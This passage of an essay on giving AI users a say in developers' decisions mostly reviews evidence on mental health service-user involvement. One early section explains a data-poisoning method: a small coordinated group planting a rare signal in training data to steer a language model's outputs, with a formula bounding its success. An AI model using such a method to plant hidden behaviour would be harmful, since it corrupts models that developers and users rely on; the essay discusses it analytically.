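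If OpenAI went public, the 23,930 people who had signed the main GPT-4o petition by October 2026 could reach that second threshold by buying about $84 of shares each. They would then have standing to sue, but would probably lose, because the law protects directors' informed and disinterested decisions unless no sensible person would approve of them. Even so, a lawsuit might force the company to show that it had considered its users.

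Developers also bind themselves through their terms of use, which are contracts. A company could use them to promise six months' notice before it withdraws a model. But companies usually reserve the right to change their terms, so such a promise would meet neither the definition of standing nor Arnstein's test for partnership. It can also be hard to know who at the company should be held to it. Aaronson and Moreno looked at the websites of OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek and found that none named a staff or board member accountable for responsible AI.

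### What users can do by leaving or withholding data

Users provide much of AI developers' revenue, so in principle they have the financial leverage that the state had in psychiatry, but each user provides only a tiny share. If everyone who signed the GPT-4o petition had been paying $20 a month and cancelled, OpenAI would have lost about $5.7 million a year. At the average rate ChatGPT gained paying users between February and December 2026, OpenAI would have replaced them in under four hours. This helps to explain why the threat of mass cancellation in February did not delay the model's retirement. Business customers, whose accounts are much larger, kept some access to the model for another seven weeks.

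People also supply developers with data, because many companies train on users' conversations. Aaronson and Moreno found that Google let users opt out, while DeepSeek did not. The model bill by Winters and colleagues would make withholding data the default. A provider would need an adult's consent before training on their chats, could not train on minors' chats at all, and could not charge more or offer a worse service to people who refused.

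But withholding data from a large model does little damage unless a great many people take part. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that when data is the limiting factor, a model's prediction error is inversely proportional to the amount of data raised to the power of about 0.095, so removing a tenth of the data raises the error by only about 1 per cent. Conversations that show how people react to a model's answers may be scarcer and more valuable than general text, so a strike that withheld them might do more damage.

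Changing data can be far more powerful than withholding it. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, considered a group that makes up a share α of the people whose data a company uses. The members all add the same signal to their data, such as an unusual pattern of characters, and pair it with the answer they want the model to learn. If the company trains the best possible classifier on everybody's data, the group's rate of success S satisfies

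S ≥ 1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α) / α

Here S is the chance that the model gives the group's answer when the signal is present, ξ is how often the signal occurs in ordinary data, and Δ (at most 1) is how strongly ordinary data points to some other answer.

If the signal appears in one ordinary text in a thousand and Δ is 1, a group with 1 per cent of contributors is guaranteed to succeed at least 90 per cent of the time, but a group with 0.1 per cent is guaranteed almost no success. The researchers also tested the idea on tens of thousands of CVs from a freelancing platform, training a language model more than 2,000 times to predict skills. The results closely followed the theory, and very small groups could control the model's predictions for texts that carried their signal.

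The same formula shows why this would not help most people who campaign about chatbots. A rare signal works because hardly anyone outside the group uses it, so the group faces little competition over its meaning. Someone who wants ChatGPT to respond differently to all distressed users can't rely on a rare signal, because those users describe their distress in ordinary language. If ξ and Δ are both 1, the formula guarantees nothing until the group includes more than half of the contributors, which for ChatGPT could mean over 600 million people.

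The theory also assumes that the company trains on whatever it receives, but a developer can filter out odd patterns, rely on other data or retrain the model. It would probably call the campaign data poisoning, with some justification, since attackers use similar methods to plant hidden behaviour in models. Users who altered a model this way would have influenced it without anyone listening to them, and they would have given the company a good excuse to keep ignoring them.

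The state owed psychiatric patients a hearing because it locked them up and treated them by force, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can cancel it and try another. That difference is a good reason to give AI users less representation in decisions about tone, price and most matters of convenience, but a poor one in decisions about safety. A person whom a chatbot has drawn into a delusion may be the least likely to want to leave, and a fourteen-year-old may not recognise the danger. Leaving also does nothing for people harmed by somebody else's use of the model.

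Leaving also doesn't always get users what they want. A patient who got out of hospital had escaped the treatment, but GPT-4o's supporters could not keep using the model by leaving OpenAI, because OpenAI had never published its weights.

On the other reading, freedom to leave gives users bargaining power that patients never had. The February threat suggests that this power is small while a company is growing quickly, though it could increase if growth stopped or rivals offered better terms. Winters and colleagues propose a right to download one's chat history in a form that other services can read, which would strengthen users' bargaining power by making it easier to switch.

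Leaving can also weaken the people who stay. Hirschman gave the example of the Nigerian railway, which kept giving poor service even though its customers could send goods by road. The shippers who cared most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, had switched to lorries, and public money covered the railway's losses. A fast-growing developer with patient investors is in much the same position. The users who know most about its models' faults can easily move to a competitor, and a user movement would then lose them as members.

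## How user representatives were chosen and treated on official bodies

Officials who agree to listen to service users still decide which users to invite, how much to tell them and what goes on the agenda. England's Department of Health faced these choices in 1997, when the government began work on national standards for mental health services. Eight service users eventually joined the group that advised on the standards. Jan Wallcraft and her colleagues interviewed six of them for *On Our Own Terms* (Sainsbury Centre for Mental Health, 2003). All six were unhappy with how the department had involved them.

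### Advising on England's national standards

The department started with a committee of experts from the mental health professions and charities. In 1998 it enlarged the committee, renamed it the External Reference Group and split it into sub-groups. The group held a two-day meeting in Stoke and reported in 1999. The government published the standards that year as the National Service Framework for Mental Health.

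Nobody had planned how to recruit users. Some came from national user groups after one person telephoned the department to complain that it had left users out. Another member joined after pointing out to her own charity that none of the people it had sent were service users. The department invited two Black members after they gave a presentation about their experiences on acute wards. Members asked for papers explaining the work, but one recalled having no idea what it was about until the meetings started.

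The users could not choose their sub-group, and some were the only service user in theirs. One who tried to change this was told at every meeting that the sub-group's chair had been too busy and had forgotten. When users asked that at least two of them always be together, other members asked why there could not also be two psychiatrists and two social workers, and told them they were lucky to be represented at all. One user was pleased to join the sub-group on outcomes for users and carers, which seemed the most relevant, but it spent most of its time on matters such as information systems for staff and rushed through users' outcomes at the end.

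Black members felt they had to speak for minority ethnic patients as well as for users in general, because the department had not invited the professionals best known for their work on race and mental health. Some Black professionals protested in a letter to the press, which left the Black users feeling that their own side had called them inexperienced. One Black member also thought that white users looked embarrassed when Black members talked about racism.

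At Stoke the users finally met as a group, but they had to give up a rest break, and by then some did not trust one another. One user overheard other members saying that the users were "too articulate" to be representative and obviously hadn't been in hospital for years. She thought the chair of the whole group must have found out, because he opened the second day by announcing that everyone there was equally representative. After that the mood improved. The members drew up ten standards and voted to rank them by importance. User involvement came first, and race and culture second.

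The published framework had seven standards, none of them on user involvement. One member remembered the department explaining that the whole document assumed user involvement. *Encouraging user involvement in mental health services* (2005) notes that the framework did call for specific arrangements to involve users and carers, but otherwise hardly mentioned them. A separate standard would have given users something to hold services to, and they felt let down without one. Officials seem to have made many changes after the group finished its work, and one user recalled that the professionals felt betrayed as well.

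Four of the six users resigned before the end. One, who was Black, left over the group's handling of race. The other three left because their organisation withdrew. They had been helping write standards for good care while the same officials, or close colleagues, prepared legislation on compulsory treatment, and it had become clear that the government would not negotiate about compulsory treatment orders. The group's remit therefore excluded the decision that mattered most to many of its user members. One user who stayed thought resigning made no difference and only made users look awkward. Some users outside the group told a member who had resigned that they should all have stayed, while others asked how anyone could have stayed so long.

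Another user on the group had a more favourable view. He declined to be interviewed about the group, but said in a general interview that he had been quite happy there. He believed that users outnumbered clinicians, and he praised the chair for working hard to make sure users were heard. His account is compatible with much of what the others said. Users could have outnumbered clinicians in the whole group and still have been alone in their sub-groups, and the chair's announcement at Stoke supports this user's praise of him. The critics were looking back at least two years later, when they knew that their favourite standard had disappeared.

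Three of the six had happier memories of an earlier body, the user group of the Mental Health Task Force, which the previous government had set up in the early 1990s. Its ten users stayed together and worked on their own projects without much interference. They even wrote a "Charter of Demands" (Rose, Barnes and colleagues, 2014, *How do managers and leaders in the National Health Service*). The three evidently did not dislike all official work. But Wallcraft and colleagues judged that the Task Force had been less effective at putting its ideas into practice.

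A national group of users and carers with various disabilities followed. One member said the group took four years to start working towards common aims, and that a new government then disbanded it. Both bodies treated their members better than the standards group did, but neither gave them standing.

### The charge of being unrepresentative

The remarks at Stoke repeated a common complaint among professionals, that particular users are too well, too articulate or too vocal to speak for the rest. Users told Wallcraft's team that some critics had also called them "too ill" or "too angry".

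Lindow, writing as a service user in 1999, suspected that professionals were using the complaint that user representatives were unrepresentative, perhaps without realising it, to resist what users were telling them. *Encouraging user involvement in mental health services* quotes Lindow asking in reply how representative the other committee members were. Lindow argued that users were there for their expertise and experience, just as the other members were, and that a group was more likely to have chosen the users. Lindow also asked whether nurses would send their least confident colleague to negotiate over working conditions.

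This reply exposes a double standard, but it does not fully answer the complaint. A psychiatrist can contribute useful knowledge to a committee without claiming that other psychiatrists agree, whereas user representatives often claim to know what other users want, and it is reasonable to ask how they know. Rose and colleagues found that senior staff conflated two ideas when they discussed this. Sometimes they meant that a person should speak on behalf of other users, and sometimes that the users on a committee should statistically resemble all users.

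No small committee can be statistically representative of service users. If officials filled eight seats by drawing names at random from all users, a minority that made up 10 per cent of users would have no seat in 43 per cent of draws (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). A representative can more easily speak for others, by consulting other users or answering to a group that chose them. The department made both difficult by recruiting the users on its standards group haphazardly and hurrying the work.

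Some evidence suggests that activists' opinions were not unusual. One activist, who had taken part in research in which users interviewed other users, told Wallcraft's team it was gratifying that the answers echoed the activists' own views. But that is an activist's opinion of the activists' own research, and others in the movement were more critical. One described the national leaders as middle-class, well-educated people who had been around since the early 1980s. Black users had good reason to say that mostly white groups did not represent them. Activists for AI users can expect similar complaints, because the few people who join a campaign about a model will rarely be typical of its users.

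The dispute was still going on when Rose and her colleagues studied three NHS trusts between 2011 and 2013 for a project called ENSUE. They interviewed 24 senior staff, whose expectations were hard to reconcile. A team leader thought former users were more reliable than people in the middle of a crisis, but there was also concern that people whose ideas came from the old hospitals might be a poor guide to what future patients would need. Users who behaved "professionally" were more welcome at meetings, yet some staff thought educated, middle-class users spoke for very few people. Each manager may have been consistent, but a user representative might have to satisfy all of them.

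### How managers used user groups

*Praise and damnation* (Harrison, Barnes and Mort, 1997) examines how health and social care managers responded to mental health user groups. Managers used these groups, which stood outside their own hierarchy, to contribute to decisions and to make those decisions legitimate. They risked a group saying or doing something they found unacceptable, and the paper gives examples of how they dealt with this while keeping their freedom to decide. In *Which champions, which people* (1998), Harrison and Mort described public consultation and user involvement as "technologies of legitimation", meaning practices that helped managers keep their authority as a growing number of groups claimed a say in policy.

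According to earlier research cited by Rose and colleagues, some managers said they sided with user groups, at least while it suited them. Questioning whether a group was representative made it easier to change sides. A manager who wanted to close a ward could say that users were in favour if a user group supported the closure, and that the group did not speak for ordinary patients if it objected.

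The ENSUE interviews show that user groups were still useful to managers in this way. A commissioner, one of the officials who buy services on the public's behalf, said that user groups could "sell a message" that a large organisation would struggle to get across. Staff also said that involving users early in a plan to close a ward would reduce "noise", such as letters to members of parliament. Another commissioner admitted that users had little voice in decisions about which services to cut. A user group's presence at a meeting is therefore poor evidence that its members influenced what happened there. The interviews don't prove that the decisions were bad, and early involvement may also have spared users some anxiety.

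### Who set the agenda

Rutter, Manley and colleagues interviewed staff at all levels and members of user groups in two London mental health trusts for *Patients or partners* (2004). They concluded that user involvement remained "in the gift of provider managers", who kept control of decisions. The trusts expected users to discuss the trusts' agendas and fit in with their ways of managing. Users wanted specific changes to services and also hoped to improve the position of people with mental health problems in society, an aim too large for most trust meetings. Omeni, Barnes and colleagues report in *Service user involvement* (2014) that only six of the 25 user group representatives in Rutter's research were satisfied with the outcomes of taking part.

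Parkes (2002), in *Feathers and Thorns*, reached a similar conclusion from research in two English mental health services between 1997 and 1999. User groups rarely got to set agendas, and the services kept control of the "rules of the game", which Parkes calls "business as usual" participation. The thesis takes its title from a user's remark that user involvement was a feather in the organisation's cap and a thorn in its side. Although Parkes, who had trained as a psychiatric nurse, writes of being appalled by the first ward, the thesis also reports that users gained confidence and became more active, and that the old roles of staff and patient had begun to blur. *User Involvement in Mental Health Services*, another local British study, found that services' control over the agenda and the rules of discussion further marginalised women who used services.

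Wallcraft's team also sent observers to seven local planning meetings, most of which dealt with implementing the new national standards. Each meeting had thirteen to sixteen people, including two to six user representatives. None of the meetings reserved time for issues that users wanted to raise. Before one meeting, an observer asked the representatives whether they had such a slot. The representatives then raised this in the meeting, and everyone agreed to include one from then on.

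Some representatives received their papers only the day before. One said that they were expected to speak for a thousand local service users. In many meetings their main job was to help decide what to cut, and the observers were surprised that user-run projects had such low priority. At one meeting, though, a man attending for the first time described his painful experience of being detained, and a psychiatrist asked him how he would like the group to respond. At another, people spoke slowly and explained things clearly for a sign language interpreter, which made the discussion easier for everyone to follow. Representatives at all seven meetings said that they felt included, although at three this had taken some time.

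### Fitting in with managers

By the time of the ENSUE study, senior staff generally accepted that users should be involved. Their reservations were mostly about how users behaved. One manager said that "some of us know how to behave in a meeting", but admitted that the NHS had not been good at explaining what it wanted from users. Others disliked anger, or worried that somebody with an "axe to grind" would take over. One suggestion was that users should leave their opinions at the door, although they were there to give those opinions and some had become involved because of how services had treated them.

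Rose and her colleagues followed six user-led organisations for about a year each. One was a campaigning group they call "metro", which held monthly meetings and invited managers to the second half. The managers wanted monitoring data, but members answered that they knew from experience what was happening in the services. The managers also advised the group to work with other organisations, such as the trust's own user group. Metro's members refused because they feared losing their independence.

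The group closed before the research ended. Rose and her colleagues think it failed because it would neither adopt the managers' norms nor form the alliances they expected. They may be partly right, but metro might have closed even if it had been more diplomatic, because its host organisation was in serious legal and financial trouble. The host had lost its main source of income, the proceeds of a charity shop, and its merger with another branch effectively closed the group.

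An arts organisation in the same trust took the opposite approach. Its chief executive was comfortable with corporate language and got on well with managers. She told the researcher that her organisation understood users' needs because users ran it, but she did not describe it to managers as user-led. Adapting to what managers wanted helped groups survive, but it did not make them secure. The arts organisation had just lost the trust funding that made up 30 per cent of its core budget, and another group, which represented people whom services tended to neglect, had to give up some control to a much larger charity.

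The three trusts also had a newer kind of representative, user governors. As foundation trusts, a type of NHS body, each had a council of mostly elected governors. Service users held 9 of the 39 seats in one trust, 7 of 36 in another and 12 of 41 in the third. Election gave these governors a clearer claim to speak for other people than the members of the 1990s standards group had, but it did not guarantee them influence. In one of the two urban trusts, where a user governor chaired a subcommittee and meetings were more relaxed, user governors were positive about what they could achieve. In the other they were angry and unsure of their role. The rural trust's user governors had some complaints, and by the end of the study some wanted to meet separately so they could act together.

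Omeni and colleagues surveyed 302 people in the same three trusts, most of them at community clinics and day centres. Forty-six per cent had taken part in some form of user involvement, and they were mostly positive about its effects. This is compatible with the dissatisfaction of Rutter's representatives, because the survey covered activities such as helping to run a day service or train staff, which a person may find worthwhile without trying to change a trust's policy. People who did try to change policy would have seen more of what managers refused to give up.

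### Co-option or growing influence

Co-option means taking critics into an institution in a way that weakens their independence without changing the institution's decisions. Many English activists thought this was happening to them. One told Wallcraft's team that governments liked a survivor movement with one or two familiar people they could "butter up" and invite to soirées. Another expected a large part of the movement to go wherever service providers' money was. A third asked how hard people would criticise the mental health system if they earned their living from it.

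Some activists became advocates, consultants or user involvement workers, often after long periods without work. They could then find that neither side accepted them, as other users called them "professional users" and professionals did not regard them as colleagues. A few were in such demand that they sat on one committee after another until stress forced them to drop out. An unpublished survey by users in 2002 found that many people who did this work felt it had damaged their mental health, while others had enjoyed it and thought it had helped them recover.

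Other activists believed that the movement had matured. One said that newcomers were often terribly angry at first but became constructive once they had vented their anger. Another probably wanted most of the same things as the most radical users, but preferred to change services from within, through discussion. Working this way could be very slow. At one high-security hospital, two activists talked to patients and wrote a structure for involving them in how the hospital worked. The board accepted it immediately, but reaching that point had taken eleven years.

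These accounts are hard to tell apart because both would lead us to expect less protest and more people in paid roles. We can partly test them using the definition of co-option, by asking whether people inside the institution could still oppose it and whether its decisions changed. The evidence on independence is mixed. National campaigning networks had declined, and metro's closure suggests that confrontational groups found it harder to survive. But three members of the standards group walked out together when their organisation told them to, which they would have been unlikely to do if the department had fully co-opted them.

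Some campaigning also continued outside official bodies. Mad Pride, a group that set out to reclaim the word "mad", drew more than 2,000 people to a music festival in 2000. Protesters also marched against the Royal College of Psychiatrists' campaign to reduce stigma, arguing that psychiatrists had created the stigma by labelling people. A movement can apparently sit on committees and protest at the same time, although the same few people may not have the energy for both.

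AI developers could co-opt their critics more easily than the NHS did. An NHS trust that hired a local activist still had to deal with other patients who had been through the same wards. The users who understand a model's failures well enough to argue with its developer are fewer and more scattered, and several might welcome a well-paid job with that developer.

### What users recommended

Wallcraft and colleagues based a set of proposals on the complaints about the standards group and on an unpublished paper by Veronica Dewan and Jim Read. They proposed that national bodies should recruit openly by asking a range of user organisations, including Black groups, to send representatives. Everyone on the body, including professionals, should have an introduction to its purpose and to the users' role. The users should have some choice about the work they do, and time and money to meet by themselves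 before or after the main meeting. They should also be able to see how their work was used in the final document.

Other proposals were that relatives should not count as users, since the two groups can conflict, and that professionals should sometimes go to user groups instead of always expecting representatives to come to them. One Black group had done something similar on its own initiative by recording its members' discussion of medication, which included a detailed plan for a contract between doctor and patient. A person with agoraphobia had suggested joining a committee by telephone, but the organisers were reluctant to try it.

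Users disagreed about some aspects of payment but generally thought it necessary. One trust paid £10 an hour or £80 a day, and let people take the money in instalments so they did not lose their benefits. It also stated in its written policy that accepting payment did not compromise a user's independence. One person estimated that supporting representatives properly across a county would also take a full-time co-ordinator, another 15 to 20 hours of paid work a week in each locality, and money for training and transport. The same person warned that without this support, goodwill would run out, people would stop coming, and professionals would conclude that user involvement did not work.

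Under the proposals, users also had a right to refuse, and professionals were to invite them only if their work could lead to real changes. Some groups already insisted on this. One had become a limited company and took part only under paid contracts. A Black users' group received invitations almost every day and had found that nearly all of them led to nothing. It now replied with a standard letter saying that its members would love to join the committee if the organisers confirmed in writing that their presence would make a real difference to Black users.

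## What user involvement changed in mental health services

Few organisers could have given that Black users' group the written assurance it wanted, because researchers had seldom checked whether involving users made a difference. In *Systematic review of involving patients in the planning and development*, Crawford, Rutter and colleagues (2002) found 337 studies of patient involvement across all kinds of health care, but only 42 papers described its effects. Of these, 31 were case studies, mostly by people who had worked on the projects.

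Involvement can affect decisions, services, or patients' health and safety. Suppose a patients' council asks a ward to stop confiscating belongings from everyone it admits. If the managers agree, and would not have done so without the request, the council has changed a decision. If the nurses then let patients keep their phones, it has also changed the service. It may still be unclear whether patients recover faster, or whether some hurt themselves with things the nurses used to take away.

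### Effects on decisions

In two of the reports that Crawford and colleagues reviewed, plans to close hospitals were changed or abandoned because patients had been involved. In others, health services set up crisis services, advocacy or help finding work at patients' request.

A more systematic count in Kent found that five mental health forums raised 57 concerns with service providers over two years, and 22 of these (39 per cent) received an acceptable response. In Stockholm, staff and diabetes patients drew up 196 plans at 17 primary care centres, and eighteen months later the centres had carried out 70 per cent of them. The higher rate doesn't show that the Stockholm centres listened better, because their staff helped write the plans and presumably left out anything they were unwilling to do. A Kent forum could also have improved its rate by raising only easy matters.

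None of the 42 papers compared places that involved patients with places that did not, so it is hard to know what managers would have done anyway. People are also more likely to write up a project that went well. In a 1980 survey, people who led public involvement in American health planning judged their own work. Of those who replied, 75 per cent thought public involvement had improved the quality of services, and 46 per cent thought it had improved people's health.

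A small but well-documented example of user influence comes from a Canadian forensic hospital, where the courts had found most patients not criminally responsible because of a mental disorder. The hospital's patient advisory committee seldom met and had no contact with senior managers until the hospital revived it in 2011. Managers then began to attend every month, and the committee's chair, a patient, met regularly with a vice-president and joined other hospital committees.

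The committee got the hospital to bring back caffeinated morning coffee, which patients had gone without for several years because staff worried about caffeine abuse. It also won a later curfew on weekends and holidays. These were minor changes, though they probably mattered to people who had typically been in the hospital for about two years. The return of coffee is fairly good evidence of the committee's influence, because the ban had lasted for years and ended after the committee took it up. But the 98 patients on the maximum security units could not attend the committee's meetings.

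Ezaydi and colleagues include this hospital in their review of how user involvement affects mental health services. Researchers interviewed 25 patients there near the start and again about eight months later, and found no significant change in their recovery, sense of empowerment or opinion of the hospital's atmosphere. The study was too small to rule out modest benefits, and only nine of the 25 had taken part in the committee. However, 11 of 24 patients thought the hospital had become moderately or much better at valuing their treatment preferences. The committee may not have caused this improvement, because the hospital had introduced peer support and a patient-led research team at the same time.

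There is even less evidence about national policy. Semrau, Lempp and colleagues (2016), in *Service user and caregiver involvement in mental health system strengthening*, found 20 relevant papers on low- and middle-income countries and judged the evidence weak. In one of these papers, McBain and colleagues compared 63 countries and regions and found that psychiatric medicines were 17 per cent more available where family organisations had helped to develop mental health law. But governments that consult families may also take mental health more seriously in other ways, which could explain the difference, and the finding concerns relatives, not users.

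### Effects on services

Many of the changes in Crawford's review were practical, such as clearer leaflets, simpler appointments, longer opening hours and better transport. These are easy to confirm, but the papers reviewed did not establish whether they improved the quality of care.

Two decades later, Ezaydi and colleagues searched 10,901 records for studies of what happened to mental health services that involved their users, and found nine. Five of them show the range of results.

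| Service | What users did | What changed | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talking therapy for ethnic minority patients, UK | Designed and delivered it with staff | Sessions in a community setting; help with problems such as debt and childcare | 73% completed treatment in a pilot |
| Jigsaw, for people aged 12 to 25, Ireland | Joined planning teams and an advisory panel | Drop-in centres; no need for a professional referral | 87% of referrals came from people other than health professionals |
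| Youth Wellness Centre, Canada | Joined design meetings and a youth council | City-centre site; mobile team | 20% more new clients in three years |
| Psychiatric wards for people with learning disabilities, UK | Gave interviews | A pharmacist to explain medicines; efforts to make ward rounds less intimidating | Patients understood their medicines better but still disliked ward rounds |
| Psychiatric service for older people, Ireland | Answered questionnaires | Easier disabled parking; home visits for some patients | Over 90% were satisfied with waiting times |

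Ezaydi and colleagues concluded that services changed more fundamentally when users had a larger part in designing them. Services that only consulted users tended to make quick fixes, such as the parking spaces. This is plausible, since people who fill in a questionnaire can answer only the questions staff thought to ask. But managers who want major changes may also be the most willing to share the design work, so their ambition could explain both the users' larger role and the more fundamental changes.

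Some of the results also follow directly from Jigsaw no longer requiring a professional referral, since many more referrals were then bound to come from elsewhere. Dropping the requirement may have helped young people who would have avoided seeing a doctor, but professionals could have done so without consulting young people.

Involving users in writing a plan does not guarantee that staff will work differently. At one mental health hospital, a group of managers, professionals and representatives of user organisations spent several months writing a plan to increase user participation. The hospital had completed most of it by April 2010, according to *Long Term Effect on Professionals' Knowledge, Practice and Attitudes towards User Involvement* (2016). An earlier controlled study of the same plan, *Effect of an institutional development plan for user participation on professionals' knowledge*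 (2011), found no significant effect on what professionals knew, did or thought. The researchers could not tell whether this was because of the plan itself, how the hospital carried it out or how they measured its effects.

More recent work has not filled the gap. *A rapid realist review of literature examining Co‐production in mental health services* (2024), which covers services for young people, found few examples of users helping to set strategy or monitor services, which would be most of a council's work. *Content, implementation, and evaluation of capacity-strengthening initiatives for public and patient involvement* (2026) relies on Ezaydi's nine studies for its account of effects on services. It reports that such studies are rare and mostly short-term, and that the evidence about policy is much weaker still.

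### Effects on patients' health

Much of the better-controlled research is about users who worked for services, not users who helped govern them. Simpson and House (2002), in *Involving users in the delivery and evaluation of mental health services*, found twelve studies with a comparison group, five of them randomised. In eight, current or former users provided services, mainly as case managers, who keep in touch with patients and co-ordinate their care. In two they trained professionals, and in the other two they interviewed other users.

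When service users worked as case managers, their clients did no worse than other patients in their symptoms, daily functioning or quality of life. In some studies, these clients stayed out of hospital for longer. Many of the case managers had schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, so the results are good evidence that people with serious mental illness can do responsible work. The case managers had training and support, but they left their jobs more often than other staff.

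The trials did not test user councils, and when Simpson and House looked for comparative studies of users' involvement in planning services, they found none. A case manager can help patients by visiting them, but a council helps only if it persuades managers to make a better decision and staff then carry it out.

The interviewing studies do suggest one way a council could be useful. Patients reported less satisfaction with services when the interviewer was a fellow user. They may have felt freer to be honest, in which case user representatives could bring managers complaints that staff never hear. Or they may have thought the interviewer wanted criticism.

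A randomised trial in the Australian state of Victoria came closer to testing users' influence on how services run. *The CORE study* (Palmer, Chondros and colleagues, 2021) covered nine teams that supported people with severe mental illness in the community. All nine eventually took part in co-design, in which users, relatives and staff plan improvements together. The researchers randomly assigned the teams to start in three groups of three, nine months apart. Teams still waiting served as a comparison for those that had begun.

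The researchers first telephoned users and relatives to ask what had gone well and what could have gone better. Separate groups of users, relatives and staff then discussed the most common problems, marking how strongly they felt about each. After six hours of training, people from all three groups held three two-hour meetings to agree on an action plan. People with experience of mental illness, or of caring for someone with it, ran the training and the meetings.

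The main outcome was the score on a recovery questionnaire, which covered matters such as hope, goals and willingness to ask for help and was scored from 24 to 120. The 287 users averaged 86.5 before their team started co-design and 84.7 after. After statistical adjustment, scores were 1.7 points worse with co-design, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 3.8 points worse to 0.4 points better. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of about 5.4 points, so an average benefit of that size is very unlikely. Quality of life did not improve either.

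Palmer and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that participants had been ill for about 18 years on average and that the changes may have missed what matters most for recovery. The second seems more likely, given what the teams did. Users had asked for more consistent support workers, medical and other help in one place, and varied local groups and drop-in sessions. In the time available, the teams updated voicemail messages and websites, produced newsletters and a calendar of events, put a feedback box near reception and arranged cover for staff on leave. Many users did not read the websites or use email much. When the trial began, the services were also shifting from group programmes on their own premises to individual outreach, and three short meetings were unlikely to reverse that.

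The teams never tried many of the users' larger ideas, so the result does not show that users' ideas fail to help patients. But it does count against co-design as services are likely to practise it, because these organisations had agreed to take part and had help from trained facilitators and a research team. Participants said they valued being heard, but the teams' users as a whole were no better off on the trial's measures.

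### The Italian centre with fewer hospitalisations

The most impressive health result in Ezaydi's review comes from the Marco Cavallo Centre in southern Italy, which users, relatives, professionals and other local people run together. A twice-weekly open assembly decides all the centre's activities. In *Comparison of a co‐produced mental health service to traditional services*, Pocobello, el Sehity and colleagues (2019) surveyed 37 of its users and 40 people at three ordinary day centres in the same region. After adjustment for differences between the groups, the Marco Cavallo users reported a 63 per cent lower rate of hospitalisation.

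This does not show that the centre kept people out of hospital. The survey's figure is, in effect, the number of times people said they had ever been in hospital for their mental health, divided by the years since they first used any mental health service. Marco Cavallo users had first used a service 15 years earlier on average, so a typical user entered the system in about 2001, but the centre opened in 2008. Nearly half of the period therefore came before anyone could have gone there, although Ezaydi and colleagues describe the figure as covering only the time since people joined.

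The two groups had also entered mental health services differently. Almost 40 per cent of the people at the ordinary centres had their first contact on a psychiatric ward, compared with 14 per cent at Marco Cavallo. People who are less ill may also be more likely to join a centre that expects them to help run it.

Adjustment can correct for some of this, but the adjusted calculation included only 55 of the 77 people. Without adjustment, the difference was 43 per cent, and chance could more easily explain it. Simply dividing each group's average number of admissions by its average number of years in the system gives a difference of only about 18 per cent.

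The survey also included a more suitable question, about what had happened since people began going to their centre. At Marco Cavallo, 72 per cent said they had not been in hospital since then, against 46 per cent elsewhere. This is encouraging, but the two groups may have differed from the start, and the answers depend on people's memory and on how long they had been attending. A stronger study would follow new users of both kinds of centre from the day they joined and check their answers against hospital records.

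Users chose what the study measured. They proposed hospitalisation as the main outcome because they regarded it as traumatic, and they asked the researchers to measure reductions in medication as well. They saw coming off medication as necessary for taking an active part in the centre, though a doctor might consider it a risk. In the survey, 39 per cent of these users said they had reduced or stopped their medication, against 22 per cent of the comparison group. Whether this was a benefit depends partly on what happened to them afterwards, which a single survey could not show.

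### Complaints, restraint and deaths

The result closest to a safety measure in Ezaydi's review is a count of complaints. On a British ward that assessed people in crisis, researchers observed and interviewed patients and relatives, who then worked with staff on improvements. During admission, staff had focused mostly on care plans and medication, while patients wanted someone to talk to them and ease their anxiety. The ward stopped applying blanket rules, such as taking away everyone's personal items, and stopped making new arrivals go through admission with two sets of staff.

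The ward then went 23 months without a formal complaint, a better record than neighbouring wards. Complaints later rose again, and the researchers thought this showed that staff and patients needed to keep working together. That may be right, but the number of complaints is an uncertain guide to safety. It can fall because care has improved, because patients have gained an easier way to raise problems, or because patients think complaining is useless.

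*Interventions to Improve Social Climate in Acute Mental Health Inpatient Settings* (2022) describes a similar project on a 20-bed British ward. Patients' ratings of almost every aspect of the ward's atmosphere were higher 19 months later, but staff ratings did not improve. Only 28 people took part, half of them patients. Few patients stay on an acute ward for 19 months, so the later patient ratings probably came from different people.

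Ezaydi and colleagues do not list restraint or deaths among the outcomes of their nine studies. Small studies could have provided little evidence about either. Suppose 2 per cent of patients suffer a serious injury in a year and a council's proposals would halve that figure. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, a simple randomised trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group, and one that randomised whole wards would need more. The Australian trial had 287 patients in total. A chatbot developer has far more users than any hospital has patients, so it could detect changes in much rarer harms by trying a proposal on some users first.

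### Whether fairness is reason enough

Many supporters of user involvement would not be troubled by the lack of evidence about its effects on health. Crawford and colleagues note that many people see involvement as a democratic or ethical requirement, and that supporters often argue that patients pay for services and therefore have a right to influence them. People who think this way can support patients' councils, as they support voting, without a trial showing that the councils speed recovery.

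Payment is a poor basis for the claim, however, because it would give a healthy taxpayer as much right to a say as a detained patient. Applied to AI, it would also exclude roughly 1.1 billion ChatGPT users who pay nothing. How decisions affect people is a better basis. Patients who cannot leave a hospital have a claim to help make its rules, even if staff would have written equally good ones.

The Australian trial does not weaken this claim, because fairness can be reason enough to involve patients even if their health stays about the same, provided the cost is reasonable. The Canadian hospital spent a total of about 200,000 Canadian dollars over 19 months on its committee, peer support and patient research. Someone who thinks the money should have gone to nurses could still agree that patients deserve a say.

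Even if nobody can show that involvement improves health, it still matters whether it influences decisions, because a fair process has to give users a real chance of changing them. The three users who left England's standards group over compulsory treatment had seats, but no such chance on the decision they cared about most. A hospital whose council has never changed anything cannot defend the arrangement as fair merely because the council meets every month.

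The argument also does not settle how much power users should have. People could defend a right to comment, half the seats on a committee or a veto as fair, and nurses, relatives and patients who never attend meetings also have claims. Suppose a patients' council persuaded a ward to stop searching rooms for dangerous objects, and serious injuries doubled as a result. The patients' right to take part would be a good reason to involve them in deciding what to do next, but not a reason to keep the new policy.

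## What AI developers' present consultation channels let users do

OpenAI has heard from members of the public and a panel of experts about whether ChatGPT should write erotica for adults. Many of the public participants were in favour, and the experts all opposed it. The company postponed the feature in August 2025, announced it in October, and told the experts it would go ahead despite their concerns. It shelved the feature in March 2026, after staff and investors had also objected. The decision was partly about safety, because the feature could deepen people's emotional dependence on a chatbot and might reach children. No report describes anyone representing ChatGPT's users in the decision.

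### OpenAI's expert council and physician network

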